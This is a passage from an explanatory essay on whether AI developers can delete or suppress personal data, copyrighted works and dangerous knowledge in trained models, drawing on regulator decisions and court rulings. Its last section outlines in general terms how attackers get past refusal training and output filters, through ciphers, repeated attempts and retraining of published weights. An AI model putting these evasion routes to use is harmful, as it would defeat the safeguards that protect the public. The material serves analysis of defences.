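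OpenAI told the regulators that it can't currently delete a person's information from a trained model. Each training step depends on all the earlier ones, and there is no record of which data changed which weights. Instead, OpenAI puts verified details, such as the person's name, on a blocklist and leaves them out of future training runs. Filters check users' prompts and the model's answers against the list.

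OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to withhold private details such as home addresses. It said this worked 98% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4 in an internal evaluation, but gave the regulators no corroboration. It still used filters rather than more training to handle individual deletion requests.

The regulators found several gaps. OpenAI acts only if it can verify that the information is about the person asking, which it often can't do if the name is common. It may also refuse requests from public figures, whom it generally identifies by whether they have a Wikipedia page. Blocking a name can also be too broad, and in Ameen's case it could stop the model from discussing her books. OpenAI has since developed a way to block particular details about a public figure and leave the rest available.

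The regulators reached different conclusions, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. The federal commissioner considered the complaint justified but "conditionally resolved" because of measures OpenAI had taken or promised, including masking personal information in new training data. OpenAI has also retired the older models. British Columbia and Alberta left the complaint unresolved because models trained on scraped data breach their consent rules. Quebec's regulator considered the part about individual rights conditionally resolved and the part about consent unresolved.

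Quebec's split decision fits the distinction between the two goals. Blocking can be part of an acceptable response to someone who doesn't want a chatbot to reveal their details, but it can't replace consent the company never got.

For some privacy complaints, suppression may work better than removal. In March 2025, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT had falsely said that a Norwegian man murdered two of his children. Jansen reports in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Ireland's regulator is now handling the complaint. ChatGPT made the murders up, so there was probably no document OpenAI could have removed to prevent the claim. Similarly, a model might guess someone's illness from what it learned about similar people. Removing that person's own data would not prevent the guess, but a refusal could.

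### Copyright: do the weights contain a copy?

OpenAI also told the Canadian regulators that its models don't store copies of the information they learned from. In November 2025, a German court had reached a different conclusion about song lyrics.

GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. It argued that simple requests made OpenAI's chatbot reproduce large parts of the lyrics word for word (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). The court agreed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, and ruled that both memorising and outputting them counted as reproduction under copyright law. A legal exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to prepare training data, but not the training itself (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*,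 2025). The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. An appeal is pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court decided a case that the picture agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge found, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

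The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. As Faegre Drinker (2025) points out, Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion contained copies of its pictures, so the English judge did not have to settle a dispute about memorisation. Getty had also dropped its claims about training and outputs by then, having accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was that importing the model into the UK was unlawful because making the weights there would have infringed copyright. The Munich case, by contrast, concerned a language model that could output the disputed works from memory.

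Getty has permission to appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. Tobitt (2025) reports that the appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", a term Getty says can apply even if no one made an actual copy.

Depending on how the appeals turn out, copyright law could require any of the three standards. If the weights aren't a copy, the developer mainly has to keep protected text and images out of the outputs, and suppression may be enough. If the Munich court is right, a model that refuses still has an unlawful copy in its weights, and the developer has to remove it. The model in that case produced the lyrics in response to simple requests, so it's unclear whether a model would still contain a copy if only further training could bring them back. If Getty's argument succeeds, the problem is how the developer made the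 model. Even complete removal might not help then, and the safest course would be to retrain without the pictures.

Copyright is less demanding than privacy in one respect, because it protects how an author expresses something and not the underlying facts. A model may explain what happens in a Harry Potter novel as long as it doesn't copy the text too closely.

No formula determines when an output is too similar to a copyrighted work. US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar", and the answer depends on the works. Bogen and colleagues add that a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the system will probably still contain the information somewhere even if the model loses it. A broad filter would also block lawful uses such as parody. Suppression can reduce the risk of infringement, but it can't guarantee that every output is legal.

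### Dangerous knowledge: who controls the weights?

For dangerous knowledge, the standard depends mostly on whether the developer keeps the weights private. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, users see only the model's answers. The developer can filter prompts and answers, train the model to refuse, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to get around these measures.

Suppose 5% of attacks get past the refusal training, and an output filter misses 10% of the harmful answers. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of attacks succeed. An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer also needs to notice repeated attempts. One trick may also defeat both defences, such as getting the model to answer in a cipher that the filter can't read. Even so, the knowledge can stay in the weights without much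 danger as long as these defences work and nobody steals the model.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and run it without filters. Bogen and colleagues point out that such a model can't provide system-level safeguards on its own, so whoever deploys it has to add them, which an attacker has no reason to do. The attacker can also retrain the model, which in Deeb and Roger's tests restored most of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. A developer who publishes weights therefore needs a removal method that withstands retraining, and filtering the pretraining data has the strongest evidence so far.

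Removing dangerous knowledge from a model doesn't eliminate the danger. A user who already has a recipe for a toxic substance can paste it into the prompt and ask the model to explain the difficult parts. The model might also work out the missing knowledge from what it still knows. Bogen and colleagues observe that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and removing all of it would make the model much less useful. Removal can still make an attacker's work harder, because a formula alone doesn't give anyone the skill to make the substance.

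Publishing the weights can raise the standard for privacy and copyright too. The EDPB says regulators may expect a public model to resist attacks better than an internal one. On the English case, Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stable Diffusion's weights enter the UK only when someone downloads them. It adds that the web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe even if Getty won its appeal.

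| Purpose | Standard required | Could alignment-style training meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a hosted chatbot from revealing someone's details | Suppression, with reasonable effort | Possibly, but filters handle individual requests better |
| Make a model anonymous under the GDPR | Extraction from the weights or answers is very unlikely | Probably not, especially if the weights are public |
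| Undo training on data used without consent | Retraining without the data, or deletion of the model | No |
| Copyright, if the weights are not a copy | Suppression of outputs that are too similar | Partly, since no training can define "too similar" |
| Copyright, if memorised text is a copy | Removal of the text from the weights | Unlikely |
| Copyright, if the way the model was made is unlawful | Probably retraining without the works | No |
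| Dangerous knowledge in a hosted model | Suppression that is hard to get around | No, it needs filters and monitoring as well |
| Dangerous knowledge in published weights | Removal that withstands retraining | No, on current evidence |
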